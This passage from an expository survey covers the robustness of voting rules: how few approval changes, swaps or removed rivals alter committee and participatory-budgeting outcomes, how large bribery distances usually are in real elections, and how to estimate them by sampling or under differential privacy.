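Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2022) point out in *Robustness of Greedy Approval Rules* that research on the margin of victory usually lets an attacker rewrite whole votes, while research on robustness counts much smaller changes. On a ranked ballot, a small change swaps two neighbouring candidates. On an approval ballot, it adds or removes one approval, or moves an approval from one candidate to another.

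The "result" is the full set of committees that tie for first place, so creating or breaking a tie counts as a change. Suppose approval voting fills three seats and the candidates have 60, 52, 47, 41 and 30 approvals. Six more approvals for the fourth candidate produce a tie for the last seat, so the radius for adding approvals is six. Moving approvals from the third candidate to the fourth takes only three moves, because each closes the gap by two. If those two candidates were already tied, a single extra approval would change the result by giving one of them the seat outright.

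### How one approval can replace a whole committee

Faliszewski, Gawron and Kusek (2026), in *Robustness of Approval-Based Multiwinner Voting Rules*, studied seven rules for electing committees.

- Approval voting elects the $k$ candidates with the most approvals.
- Satisfaction approval voting gives each voter one point, split equally among the candidates that voter approves.
- The Chamberlin–Courant rule chooses the committee that gives the most voters at least one member they approve.
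- Proportional approval voting (PAV) counts a voter's first approved member as one point, the second as half a point, the third as a third, and so on. The committee with the most points wins.
- Greedy versions of Chamberlin–Courant and PAV add one member at a time, always the one who raises the committee's score most.
- Phragmén's rule gives all voters virtual money at the same steady rate. As soon as a candidate's supporters have one unit between them, they buy that candidate a seat and their balances return to zero.

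Every rule turned out to have a robustness level of either 1 or $k$.

| Rule | Level, adding or removing an approval | Level, moving an approval | Finding the radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 1 | 1 | Polynomial time |
| Satisfaction approval voting | $k$ | 1 | Polynomial time |
| Chamberlin–Courant, PAV | $k$ | $k$ | NP-hard |
| Greedy Chamberlin–Courant, greedy PAV, Phragmén | $k$ | $k$ | NP-complete |

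Five voters are enough to show how one approval can replace a committee of two. The candidates are $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$.

| Voter | Approves |
|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$, $b_1$ |
| 2 | $a_1$, $b_2$ |
| 3 | $a_2$, $b_1$ |
| 4 | $a_2$, $b_2$ |
| 5 | $a_1$ |

Under Chamberlin–Courant, $a_1$ and $a_2$ win because every voter approves one of them, and no other pair satisfies more than four voters. If voter 5 moves one approval from $a_1$ to $b_1$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ become the only pair that satisfies all five, so both original members lose their seats. PAV gives the same two results, with five points for the winning pair and at most four and a half for any other. The two greedy rules and Phragmén's rule also select the same winners before and after the change.

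These rules reward candidates whose supporters don't overlap. Once $a_1$ has a seat, $a_2$ is the best partner because the two have no supporters in common. Replacing $a_1$ with $b_1$ therefore makes $b_2$ the best partner. Approval voting doesn't take overlap into account. On the original ballots it elects $a_1$ with any one of the others, who tie on two approvals each. After the change it elects $b_1$ with any one of the others, so $a_2$ could keep a seat.

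Satisfaction approval voting also adds up points for each candidate separately, so its level of $k$ is more surprising. Suppose one voter approves $a_1$ and $a_2$, and another approves $b_1$ and $b_2$. All four candidates have half a point, so $a_1$ and $a_2$ form one of the tied committees. If the first voter also approves $b_1$, that voter's point splits three ways, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ drop to a third of a point each. Since $b_1$ now has five sixths of a point and $b_2$ still has half, they replace both members. Moving an approval from one candidate to another leaves the number of approvals on the ballot unchanged, so it affects only those two candidates' scores and can replace only one member.

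Bredereck and colleagues proved that a high robustness level is connected to the difficulty of finding the winners. Suppose a rule picks the committee with the highest score, this score is easy to calculate, and one change never replaces more than two members. A computer could start with blank ballots, on which all committees tie, and add the real approvals one at a time. After each addition, it would only have to check committees that differ from the last winner by at most two members, so it would find a winning committee in polynomial time. But finding one is NP-hard under Chamberlin–Courant and PAV, so unless P equals NP, neither rule can have a fixed limit on how many members one change replaces.

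Levels between 1 and $k$ are possible, but Bredereck and colleagues found them only in rules they constructed. One of these rules fills half the seats by Borda scores and the other half by a ranked version of Chamberlin–Courant, and a single swap can replace about half of the committee.

### Radius and continuity

Under approval voting, the radius follows from the gap between the last candidate elected and the first one left out, as in the three-seat example. Faliszewski and colleagues give a polynomial-time method for calculating the chance that the result stays the same after a given number of approvals are added at random. Under satisfaction approval voting, finding the radius is still easy, but calculating this chance is #P-hard.

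For Chamberlin–Courant and PAV, even checking whether a set of changes has altered the result seems to be intractable, because it involves finding the winning committees. This check is easy for the greedy rules and Phragmén's, since anyone can quickly rerun the count, but finding the smallest set of changes that alters the result is still NP-complete.

The robustness level is a worst case over all elections, but a council that has just voted again may want to know how many of its current members can stay. If several committees tie, it can choose the one with the most current members. *Multiwinner Temporal Voting with Aversion to Change* (Zech, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) shows that finding this committee is computationally easy under approval voting. Under Chamberlin–Courant and PAV, it is hard to tell whether any current member can stay, even when the new ballots differ from the old ones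 by a single approval. In the paper's experiments, breaking ties by a fixed order of candidates was far from the best way to keep current members.

### How close a rejected project came to winning

In participatory budgeting, a city lets residents decide how to spend part of its budget. Residents propose projects with stated costs, and voters usually approve as many as they like. Most cities then use a greedy rule, which goes through the projects from most to least approved and funds each one that the remaining money can cover. If all projects cost the same, this rule is equivalent to electing a committee by approval voting.

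Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Project Performance in Participatory Budgeting*, give an example with ten voters and a budget of 10.

| Project | Cost | Approvals | Outcome under the greedy rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 7 | 6 | Funded, leaving 3 |
| *b* | 4 | 4 | Too expensive |
| *c* | 3 | 3 | Funded, leaving 0 |
| *d* | 2 | 2 | No money left |
| *e* | 2 | 1 | No money left |

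Project *b* needs three more approvals to overtake *a*, or two if the tie-break favours it. The rule would then fund *b* first and have too little left for *a*, so the money would go to *b*, *c* and *d*. Project *b* would also be funded if it cost 3 instead of 4, and would then replace *c*. Project *d* needs one or two more approvals to overtake *c*, but lowering its cost would not help, because *c* uses up the budget first.

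The greedy rule leaves four of the ten voters in this example with nothing they approved. The Method of Equal Shares is meant to prevent this by dividing the budget equally among the voters, here one unit each, and letting supporters buy projects together. The six supporters of *a* can't afford it, but the supporters of *b*, *c* and *d* can afford theirs, so those three projects win.

Under this method, it also matters who the new supporters are. Project *e* has one supporter and costs two units. If the two voters who paid for *d* also approved *e*, the three would buy *e* instead. Two new approvals from *b*'s supporters would not get *e* funded, because those voters spend all their money on *b*. Boehmer and colleagues therefore calculate three numbers for each rejected project: the fewest new approvals that could get it funded, the number that would get it funded whoever gave them, and the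 number that would give it a 50% chance if the new supporters were random voters. Under the greedy rule, all three are the same.

They tested these measures on 551 elections from Pabulib, a public collection of participatory budgeting data, using Equal Shares to select projects and Phragmén's rule to spend any leftover money. About a tenth of the rejected projects needed almost twice as many approvals in the worst case as in the best case. But as random voters added approvals, a project's chance of funding usually rose quickly from near zero to near one, so the 50% figure is a good practical guide. Of the 3,639 rejected projects, 1,605 could probably have won if enough of their supporters had approved nothing else.

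The Polish town of Wieliczka was the first to use Equal Shares, in a 2023 vote on how to spend one million złoty on environmental projects. Boehmer and colleagues worked out what three of the losing proposers could have learned from the 6,586 ballots.

| Project | Cost (złoty) | Votes | Extra votes needed | Cost reduction needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 100,000 | 496 | About 3% | About 20% |
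| 18 | 51,000 | 163 | About 25% | About 20% |
| 67 | 16,500 | 140 | About 15% | About 70% |

The extra votes here come from new voters who approve only that project. Project 21 came very close to being funded, and Boehmer and colleagues suggest submitting it again with a slightly stronger campaign. Project 18 had so few supporters that it would have lost even if none of them had approved any other project. Project 67's supporters had spent nearly all their money on more popular projects by the time its turn came, so it lost mainly because it competed with those projects for the same voters.

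### Fragile decisions in real city budgets

Usually only 4% to 10% of a city's residents vote on participatory budgets, and many of them face a long list of projects. Some may not read the whole list, and others may vote only because they happened to see an advertisement. In *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (2023), Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues tested how easily random changes in the votes would alter which projects win.

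They took 460 elections from Pabulib and made 100 altered copies of each at every noise level from 1% to 25%. At a noise level of 5%, they randomly redrew about 5% of the voters' yes-or-no decisions on projects, aiming to keep the average number of approvals per voter the same. Many decisions come out the same when redrawn, so fewer than 5% change. The 50%-winner threshold is the lowest tested noise level at which the set of funded projects changes in most of the copies. The table shows how many of the 460 elections had low thresholds under four rules. The greedy rule by value ranks projects by approvals per unit of cost instead of total approvals.

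| Rule | Threshold of 5% or less | 10% or less | 25% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 17 | 34 | 77 |
| Greedy by value | 41 | 67 | 128 |
| Phragmén | 47 | 86 | 151 |
| Equal Shares | 75 | 121 | 187 |

Under the greedy rule, 383 of the 460 outcomes stayed the same in at least half of the copies at the highest noise level. Equal Shares was much more sensitive, and in 24 elections 1% noise was enough to change the outcome in most copies. Under the greedy rule, a changed approval matters only if it alters the order of the projects, but under Phragmén and Equal Shares it can also change who pays for a project and therefore what those voters can afford later.

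When the outcome changed, the list of funded projects seldom changed completely. On average, more than 95% of the funded projects kept their funding under every rule and at every noise level, and often a single project was much less secure than the rest. Expensive projects tended to be more fragile, except under the greedy rule. The number of voters or projects did not predict how robust an election was.

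The most fragile result under the greedy rule came from Wrzeciono Młociny, a part of Warsaw, in 2019. These were the projects involved.

| Votes | Cost (złoty) | Funded |
|---|---|---|
| 274 | 48,520 | Yes |
| 271 | 44,700 | Yes |
| 270 | 90,000 | Yes |
| 269 | 30,000 | Yes |
| 268 | 185,472 | No |
| 230 | 32,000 | Yes |
| 209 | 80,700 | Yes |
| 193 | 21,800 | Yes |

The project with 268 votes lost because too little money remained when its turn came. Two changed approvals could have put it ahead of the project with 269 votes, and it would then have won. The project with 209 votes would then almost always have lost its funding, although its own support had not changed. The 209-vote project kept its funding in 77% of the simulations with about ten random changes across all the ballots, but in only 47.5% with about 100 changes.

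Because projects affect one another in this way, the best way to help a project may be to add approvals for a different one. Boehmer and colleagues proved that, under the greedy rule, it is NP-complete to decide whether adding or removing a given number of approvals can get a particular project funded, even when there is only one voter.

Boehmer and colleagues found three patterns among fragile winners. Some projects' chances of being funded kept falling as noise increased, which suggests that they won by luck. Others dropped to about 50% and stayed there, so they were effectively tied with a rejected project. In one election, two funded projects had 458 and 555 votes, while two rejected ones had 457 and 554, and a little noise gave each of the four about an even chance. A city could fund all four or choose among them on other grounds. In the third pattern, a project's chances fell and then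 recovered, which is harder to interpret and requires looking at the individual case. Boehmer and colleagues recommend this analysis after every participatory budget, and suggest that an extremely fragile result could justify an audit or a new vote.

### Removing rivals instead of changing votes

A project can also lose because of which other projects are on the ballot. Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory Budgeting Project Strength via Candidate Control*, keep the votes fixed and count how many rival projects would have to be removed for a rejected one to win. In the ten-voter example, removing *a* would leave enough money for *b*, *c* and *d* under the greedy rule. Project *e* would win only if two rivals were removed, and the cheapest such pair is *c* and *d*, which together cost 5.

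They applied this test to 543 Pabulib elections. The table shows the share of rejected projects that could have won if the right one, two or three rivals had been missing.

| Rule | Share of rejected projects |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 47% |
| Phragmén | 43% |
| Equal Shares | 40% |
| Greedy by value | 37% |

In most of these cases, removing one rival was enough. But that rival could be an expensive project that was never likely to miss the deadline or break the entry rules, so this doesn't mean that nearly half of the losers came close to winning. Faliszewski and colleagues therefore also look for the cheapest set of rivals to remove, and calculate a project's chance of winning if one, two or three random projects are removed.

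The random version can also identify a project's main rival. In a 2019 vote in Warsaw's Ursynów district, project 1806 had almost no chance of winning under the greedy rule unless project 210 was among those removed. The proposer of a losing project could study what that rival did better. City officials sometimes find extra money for popular projects that lost, and they could use each project's overall chance of winning to help choose among them.

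These chances are only loosely related to the number of extra votes a project needed, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.45 depending on the rule and the number of projects removed. In the ten-voter example, *b* and *e* both need two or three more approvals, but *b* needs one rival removed and *e* needs two.

Under the greedy rule, finding the best set of rivals to remove is like the knapsack problem of choosing which US states to flip. It is hard only when the project costs are enormous numbers. For both greedy rules, the calculations for all 543 elections took less than 51 minutes. Under Phragmén and Equal Shares, finding the best set is NP-complete even if all projects cost the same. Trying every set of up to three projects took 38,000 hours of processor time for Phragmén and 5,000 for Equal Shares.

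## How large the number usually is, and estimating it from a sample

In a two-candidate election with a million voters, the bribery distance could be anything from one vote to half a million. Xia proved that, under certain assumptions, it grows in proportion to either the number of voters or the square root of that number.

### The square root or a fixed share

The theorem assumes that the number of candidates is fixed and that each voter's ranking is an independent random draw from the same probability distribution, which gives every possible ranking some chance. It covers all positional scoring rules, approval voting, Bucklin, plurality with runoff, IRV, Copeland, maximin and ranked pairs. For $n$ voters, exactly one of these statements is then true:

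- For any level of confidence short of certainty, there is a constant $\beta$ such that the distance in large elections lies between $\sqrt{n}/\beta$ and $\beta\sqrt{n}$ with at least that probability.
- There is a constant $\beta > 0$ such that the chance of the distance being at least $\beta n$ approaches 1.

If a million voters each choose between two candidates by tossing a fair coin, the lead has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n}$, or 1,000 votes. The distance is half the size of the lead and averages about 400. If each voter instead has a 51% chance of choosing candidate *a*, the expected lead is 20,000 and the distance is about 10,000, give or take a few hundred.

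| Voters | Typical distance, even split | Typical distance, 51 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 40 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 400 | 10,000 |
| 100,000,000 | 4,000 | 1,000,000 |

With more candidates, the size of the distance depends on whether the underlying probabilities contain a tie that affects the winner. Suppose each voter has a 40% chance of ranking *a* first, and a 30% chance each for *b* and *c*. Under plurality, the tie between *b* and *c* doesn't affect the winner, so the distance grows in proportion to the number of voters. Under IRV, it can. If nearly all of *c*'s voters prefer *b* to *a*, and nearly all of *b*'s voters prefer *a* to *c*, then *b* wins when *c* is eliminated first, and *a* wins when *b* is. By chance, *b* and *c* typically finish only about $\sqrt{n}$ votes apart, so a briber needs roughly that many votes to reverse their order.

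### When votes are not independent

Real voters share regions, parties and campaigns, so their votes tend to move together. Mulligan and Hunter (2001), in *The Empirical Frequency of a Pivotal Vote*, give the example of husbands and wives who always vote alike. In the coin-tossing election, this would raise the average distance from 400 to about 560, because there would be half as many tosses and each would count twice. If people voted in blocs of 100, the average would be 4,000. A scandal that moved 1% of all voters from one candidate to the other would change the lead by 20,000 votes, far more than the coin tosses usually change it.

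Two later papers relax the assumption that all voters share one distribution. Xia (2020), in *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*, lets voters' underlying preferences be correlated in any way, as long as the remaining randomness in each vote is independent. Xia (2022), in *The Impact of a Coalition*, uses a similar model to study how often a group of $B$ voters could change the winner. For many common rules, the chance in the worst case is of order $B/\sqrt{n}$ until it levels off, so correlated preferences can make close results rarer but can't push their frequency above that order. In the coin-tossing election with a million voters, ten bribes would be enough about 1.7% of the time, and 100 bribes about 16% of the time. If someone can first alter a fixed share of the votes, however small, the worst-case chance no longer shrinks as the election grows.

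The 2020 paper also shows that purely random votes can be a misleading model of real elections. If every ranking is equally likely, ties become rare in large elections under most rules, but under Copeland their probability doesn't shrink to zero. Yet in PrefLib, a public collection of real rankings, only 2.6% of elections were tied under Copeland and 1.6% under Borda. Under the veto rule, which gives a point to every candidate except the one ranked last on each ballot, 31.3% were tied. Many of those elections had more candidates than voters, so several candidates could avoid last place on every ballot.

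### How often elections are nearly tied

Most American legislative elections are not close. Mulligan and Hunter collected data on 16,577 contested elections for the US House of Representatives from 1898 to 1992 and 40,036 for state legislatures from 1968 to 1989. The median lead was 22% of the votes in the House elections and 25% in the state elections. Under plurality, the median bribery distance was therefore about 11% of the votes in the House elections and 12.5% in the state elections.

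| Official result | US House | State legislatures |
|---|---|---|
| Tied | 0 | 2 |
| Lead of one vote | 1 | 7 |
| Lead of two to nine votes | 5 | 79 |
| All contested elections | 16,577 | 40,036 |

The winner led by nine votes or fewer in about one state election in 460 and one House election in 2,800. Changing five votes in any of these elections would have unseated the winner or at least produced a tie.

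These frequencies fit neither of the theorem's two cases if every election has the same underlying split. Mulligan and Hunter estimate that one in 6,000 state elections with about 20,000 votes ends in a tie or a one-vote win. If each vote were a fair coin toss, about one in 120 would. With a fixed split of 61 to 39, roughly the average in the House data, practically none would.

The data are easier to explain if each election has its own split. For a near-tie, the split must fall within about $1/\sqrt{n}$ of even, and chance must then make the totals nearly equal, which has a probability of about $1/\sqrt{n}$. Near-ties should therefore occur with a frequency proportional to $1/n$. Mulligan and Hunter found roughly this pattern, except in House elections with fewer than 30,000 to 40,000 votes. So most elections belong to the proportional case, and the square-root case describes the few whose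 electorates are almost evenly divided.

Evidence from other countries also supports proportional growth. In *Universal Statistics of Competition in Democratic Elections*, Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2024) model the lead as a random share of turnout, with three candidates of random popularity. Given only turnout figures, the model reproduces the spread of leads in most of the 34 countries they studied. The exceptions they highlight are Belarus and Ethiopia, where earlier studies had already questioned whether elections were fair. The average lead in the model is about 20% of the votes, which would make the average distance about 10%.

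Pal, Kumar and Santhanam (2025), in *Voter Turnouts Govern Key Electoral Statistics*, divided the ratio of lead to turnout by its average for elections of the same size. They found that the result follows the same curve in Indian polling booths with about 1,000 voters and in constituencies with about a million. The average ratio could still be smaller in larger elections.

### What "one vote in 15,000" means

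Papers on close elections often repeat a figure from Mulligan and Hunter, that one in every 15,000 voters in US state elections casts a decisive vote. All of those decisive votes come from nine of 40,036 elections, so the figure doesn't mean that a typical election with 15,000 voters has one decisive voter. Boehmer and colleagues cite it in the 2022 paper as evidence that extremely close elections are more common than people might expect, but Mulligan and Hunter conclude that such elections are rarer than the model of independent voters predicts.

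Mulligan and Hunter define a vote that "mattered" as one for a candidate who tied or won by a single vote. The nine state elections had 61,328 votes out of about 947 million, or one in 15,400, but the 61,328 includes votes for the losers. Without those, which the definition excludes, the rate is about one in 25,500. The House figure already leaves out the loser's votes. The working paper rounds it to one in 100,000, and the published article (2003) gives one in 89,000.

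Even the official totals are uncertain. Mulligan and Hunter checked newspaper reports on all ten tied or one-vote elections and found that only five had really ended that way. In the 1910 House race in New York, a recount found an arithmetic error and the winner's lead grew from one vote to six. In a 1978 race for the North Dakota senate, a second recount gave the seat to the other candidate by six votes. Corrections can also make a result closer. In a 2022 race for the Connecticut House, a recount cut the lead from six votes to one, according to The Daily Signal (2026). Because Mulligan and Hunter checked only the ten closest results, they may have missed other elections that were really tied or decided by one vote.

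### Estimating the distance from a sample

Finding the exact distance requires the full set of votes, but a random sample can give an estimate. In *Estimating the Margin of Victory of an Election using Sampling*, Dey and Narahari look for an estimate $\hat{M}$ of the true distance $M$ that satisfies

$$|\hat{M} - M| \le cM + \varepsilon n$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$. The first part of the allowed error is a share of the distance itself, and the second is a share of all $n$ votes. For plurality they achieve $c = 0$ with a sample of

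$$\frac{12}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

votes, however many voters or candidates there are. To be within 10% of all votes with 99% confidence, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.01, so the sample needs 6,358 votes. The paper gives 3,600 for this example, but by its own formula that is enough for only 90% confidence.

Suppose a city has a million voters and officials draw 6,400 votes at random. Candidate *a* has 3,520, *b* has 1,600 and *c* has 1,280. In the sample, *a* leads *b* by 1,920 votes, or 30%. The estimated distance is half that percentage of the million voters, or 150,000. Under the guarantee, the true distance is between 50,000 and 250,000.

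That is accurate enough to show that this election wasn't close, but it would be little use in a tight race. Reducing the error to 1% of all votes takes a sample 100 times as large, about 636,000 votes. The guarantee is conservative, though, and for a close two-candidate race the usual normal approximation gives about 16,600 votes for the same accuracy. Either way, halving the error takes a sample four times as large, and Dey and Narahari prove that no method can avoid this kind of growth.

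For the other rules studied, the sample size also depends on the number of candidates, $m$, because $\ln(2m/\delta)$ replaces $\ln(2/\delta)$. Going from three candidates to 30 increases the sample by only about 36%. Under plurality, adding candidates doesn't increase the sample size, because each voter names one candidate and so all the candidates share the same total number of votes. The table gives the sample sizes for five candidates, again with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.01$.

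| Rule | Votes to sample | Error allowed in addition to 10% of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 6,358 | None |
| Approval | 8,290 | None |
| Borda, Bucklin | 8,290 | A third of the distance |
| Maximin | 16,579 | A third of the distance |
| Copeland | 66,315 | A larger share, which approaches the whole distance as candidates are added |

The extra error arises because the method estimates candidates' scores, which don't determine the distance exactly. Under Borda, bribing a voter who prefers the winner to the runner-up closes the score gap by between $m - 1$ and $2(m - 1)$ points. In the 100-voter election, *b* leads *a* by 37 points and $m - 1$ is 2, so the gap alone only narrows the distance to between 10 and 19. The method divides the gap by $1.5(m-1)$, which gives about 12, but the true distance is 10.

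Maximin and Copeland are on the list although finding their exact distances is NP-complete. The estimates instead use the quick approximations from Xia's work, which makes their error larger. The paper gives no such method for IRV or ranked pairs.

For elections split into districts, *Sampling-Based Winner Prediction in District-Based Elections* (2022) gives a method that samples districts first and then votes within them. The number of districts to sample grows with $1/\varepsilon^4$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error, so halving the error requires 16 times as many districts. Few countries have enough districts for this to be practical.

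### How decisive a private election must be

Even after a complete and accurate count, officials may publish the wrong winner if they add noise to protect voters' privacy. Differential privacy limits how much the published result can reveal about a single voter: changing one ballot can multiply or divide the probability of any result by at most $e^{\lambda}$, where a smaller $\lambda$ means more privacy. *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, from August 2026, analyzes how large the bribery distance must be for the published winner to remain correct with high probability.

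If voters trust a central counter with their ballots, the answer is remarkably small. The counter calculates the true winner and the distance $M$, then picks the published result at random. Each wrong result has a weight of $e^{-\lambda M/2}$, compared with 1 for the true winner. This protects privacy because one voter can change the distance by at most one. With $m$ candidates, the published winner is correct with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if

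$$M \ge \frac{2\ln((m+1)/\delta)}{\lambda} + 1.$$

For five candidates, $\lambda = 1$ and a 1% chance of error, a distance of 14 votes is enough, whether the election has 1,000 voters or 100 million.

Voters who don't trust the counter can add the noise themselves. The required distance then grows with $\sqrt{n}$, even with two candidates and even if the counter can ask voters several rounds of questions. In randomized response, a simple method of this kind, each voter reports their true choice with a fixed probability (about 73% when $\lambda = 1$) and the opposite choice otherwise. For a million voters and a 1% chance of error, the distance must then be about 2,200. A 51 to 49 election has a distance of 10,000, which is more than enough. But if the distance were 400, as is typical for an evenly split electorate, the published winner would be correct only about 66% of the time.

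IRV is difficult under both arrangements. A distance of 14 would in principle be enough for the trusted counter, but the counter has to know the distance to set the weights. The paper proves that even approximating the IRV distance to within a factor of $n^{0.99}$ is NP-hard, a much stronger result than Xia's factor of 2. It also shows that no other polynomial-time method can match this accuracy unless randomized algorithms can solve every NP problem quickly. Maximin avoids this problem because its distance is easy to approximate. In the same example, 27 votes are enough.

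When voters add their own noise under IRV and report only once, each report has to cover every set of candidates that might remain in the count. The paper's method then needs a distance of order $2^{m/2}\sqrt{n}$. If the counter instead asks voters again after each elimination, the method needs a distance of order $m^2\sqrt{n}$, which is much smaller when there are many candidates.

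## Small changes inside votes and the winner's chance of surviving them

The bribery distance counts a rewritten ballot as one change, whether the voter swapped two similar candidates or reversed the whole ranking. Boehmer and colleagues object to this in the 2022 paper because people are more likely to change their minds a little than a lot. They compare two plurality elections with 99 voters.

| | 50 voters | 49 voters |
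|---|---|---|
| First election | *a*, *b*, then the others | *b*, then the others, *a* last |
| Second election | *a*, then the others, *b* last | *b*, *a*, then the others |

Candidate *a* wins both elections by 50 to 49, so the score gap and the bribery distance are both one. In the first election, *b* wins if a single supporter of *a* swaps their top two candidates. In the second, according to Boehmer and colleagues, at least one of *a*'s supporters would have to change their mind drastically and move *b* from last place to first.

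Small changes can unseat *a* in both elections, but the elections differ in how likely this is. If two of *a*'s supporters in the second election exchange their first and second choices, *a* drops to 48 votes and *b* wins with 49, although no voter ranks *b* higher than before. Even one such exchange produces a tie.

Suppose each voter independently has a 10% chance of swapping their top two candidates. In the first election, the votes *a* loses go to *b*, while the votes *b* loses go to candidates with no chance of winning. Candidate *a* stays the sole winner about 17% of the time. In the second election, the votes *b* loses go to *a*, who stays the sole winner about 87% of the time.

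### The fewest swaps that unseat a winner

A swap exchanges two neighbouring candidates on one ballot. The swap distance between two rankings is the smallest number of swaps that turns one into the other, which equals the number of candidate pairs they put in opposite orders. With $m$ candidates it is at most $m(m-1)/2$, so reversing a ballot with ten candidates takes 45 swaps.

In swap bribery, the briber pays for each swap of two adjacent candidates on a ballot instead of paying for each voter. *Swap Bribery* (2009), by Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, introduced the problem and let each swap on each ballot have its own price. Finding the cheapest swaps that elect a chosen candidate takes polynomial time under plurality but is NP-hard under many other rules, including Borda.

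*On Elections with Robust Winners* (Shiryaev, Yu and Elkind, 2013) studies the destructive version, mainly with every swap costing the same. It looks for the fewest swaps after which the current winner no longer wins alone, and gives a polynomial-time method for every positional scoring rule. For each rival, the method calculates how much one, two, three or more swaps on each ballot could reduce the winner's lead. It then finds the best way to divide the swaps among the ballots, using a table like the one for choosing which US states to flip.

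Under Borda, a simpler method is to start with the ballots where the rival is closest below the winner. Moving the winner down one place or the rival up one place closes the gap between them by one point, but swapping the two when they are adjacent closes it by two.

In the 100-voter election from the first section, *b* wins under Borda with a lead of 37 points over *a*. Swapping *b* and *a* on each of the ten *c*, *b*, *a* ballots closes the gap by 20 points. Moving *b* to the bottom of a *b*, *c*, *a* ballot takes two swaps and closes the gap by three points, so six of these ballots are enough to close the remaining 17. The total is 22 swaps, while the bribery distance is ten voters. Under plurality, *a* wins, and the number of swaps and the bribery distance are both six, because one swap on each of six *a*, *b*, *c* ballots produces the tie.

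Under both rules, the minimum number of swaps needed is between half the score gap and the whole gap. No swap closes the gap by more than two points, and the briber can always find one that closes it by at least one. Counting swaps distinguishes small changes from large ones, but it adds little to the score gap as a measure of closeness. It gives the same result for both 99-voter elections, since one swap ends *a*'s sole victory in each.

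Shiryaev and colleagues also asked how secure a winner can be under each rule. With 100 voters and ten candidates, the maximum for plurality is 88 swaps. Even if everyone ranks the same candidate first, at least 12 voters must share a second choice. Swapping the top two candidates on those 12 ballots gives the rival 12 votes, and 76 more swaps on other ballots reduce the winner's total from 88 to 12.

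Borda winners can be much safer. In one election that Shiryaev and colleagues construct, everyone ranks the winner first, half the voters rank the other candidates in one order, and half rank them in the reverse order. With 100 voters and ten candidates, unseating that winner takes 410 swaps. In large elections, the largest number of swaps needed to unseat a Borda winner is about 0.5 times the number of voters multiplied by the number of candidates. For a rule that names a sole winner only if one candidate beats all the others head to head, it is between 0.167 and 0.183 times that product.

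An earlier study, *On the Robustness of Preference Aggregation in Noisy Environments* (Procaccia, Rosenschein and Kaminka, 2007), ranked plurality and Borda the other way round. It measured the share of possible swaps that would leave the winner unchanged in each rule's most fragile election. Under plurality, only a swap of the top two candidates on a ballot can change the winner, so with ten candidates at least eight out of nine single swaps are harmless in any election. Under Borda, every swap changes two candidates' scores. The two results are compatible because the later study measured each rule's safest election.

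Unequal prices make the problem harder for some rules. Shiryaev and colleagues conjectured that unseating a winner would then be hard under Borda, and also under rules that give one point to each voter's top $k$ candidates, for any fixed $k$ of two or more. Hogrebe (2022) reports in *From Elections to Tournaments* that the problem is NP-complete under Borda, as they conjectured, even if only one voter will take bribes. Under the top-$k$ rules, however, a polynomial-time method exists for any fixed $k$.

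Shiryaev and colleagues consider counting swaps more suitable when voters are unsure of their own preferences or make mistakes on the ballot paper, and counting whole votes more suitable when voting machines are faulty.

### The chance of surviving random swaps

The fewest swaps still describe a briber who knows exactly where to make them. To measure the effect of accidental changes, Boehmer and colleagues calculate a candidate's winning probability. For candidate $c$ and a swap distance $r$, it is

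$$P_c(r) = \frac{\text{number of elections at distance } r \text{ that } c \text{ wins}}{\text{number of elections at distance } r}.$$

The distance between two elections is the sum of the swap distances between their corresponding ballots. A candidate who ties for first place counts as a winner.

If the 99-voter elections have four candidates, each ballot allows three single swaps, so each election has 297 others at distance one. In 50 of those near the first election, *b* wins outright. Near the second election, 50 end in a tie, which counts as a win for *a*. At distance two, each has 44,154 others.

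| Random swaps | *a* wins or ties, first election | *a* wins or ties, second election |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 100% |
| 2 | 75% | 97% |

These numbers are easy to count because the ballots are regular. In general, the count is #P-hard, even under plurality. Boehmer and colleagues prove this in the 2020 paper by translating another counting problem into an election.

Suppose there are three workers and three jobs, each worker can do only some of the jobs, and we want to fill two of the jobs with different workers. Finding one way to do this is easy, even when all these numbers are large, but counting all the ways is #P-hard.

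The candidates in the matching election are all the workers and jobs, a favourite, a "source" and a "sink". The source has five first-place votes, the sink has one and every other candidate has three. The favourite can therefore tie for the win only if the source loses two votes and no other candidate ends up with more than three.

Three kinds of ballot allow votes to move from the source to the sink:

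- For each worker, one ballot ranks the source first and that worker second.
- For each job a worker can do, one ballot ranks the worker first and the job second.
- For each job, one ballot ranks the job first and the sink second.

A swap on the first kind of ballot moves a vote from the source to a worker, who then has one too many. A swap on the second kind moves the extra vote to a job, and a swap on the third moves it to the sink. Moving two votes this way takes six swaps, and the proof allows exactly six. Each worker can receive only one vote from the source, and each job can pass only one to the sink, so the two routes can't share a worker or a job. Each successful set of swaps therefore corresponds to one way of filling two jobs. Extra candidates, who already have three votes each, sit lower on the ballots and block any other route. Anyone who could count the elections that the favourite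 wins could also count the ways of filling the jobs.

Counting is also #P-hard under Borda. It can be hard even when finding the cheapest successful bribe is easy, for example when the briber may only move the current winner down the ballots. Under plurality, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of voters, which makes it more manageable for small electorates. Boehmer and colleagues leave open whether it is also fixed-parameter tractable in the number of candidates.

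For larger elections, a computer estimates the probability by generating 500 random elections at a given distance, finding the winner of each and recording how often each candidate wins. The chance that such an estimate is off by more than ten percentage points is below 0.1%.

To draw a fair sample, the program calculates how many elections correspond to each way of dividing the $r$ swaps among the ballots, and picks a division with probability proportional to that number. It then replaces each ballot with a random ranking that is the assigned number of swaps away. For the 99 voters and two swaps, it would put both swaps on the same ballot with a probability of 495 in 44,154, or about 1.1%. Making $r$ random swaps one after another would not produce a fair sample, because some swaps would undo others and some elections can be reached in more ways than others.

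### Mallows noise and the 50%-winner threshold

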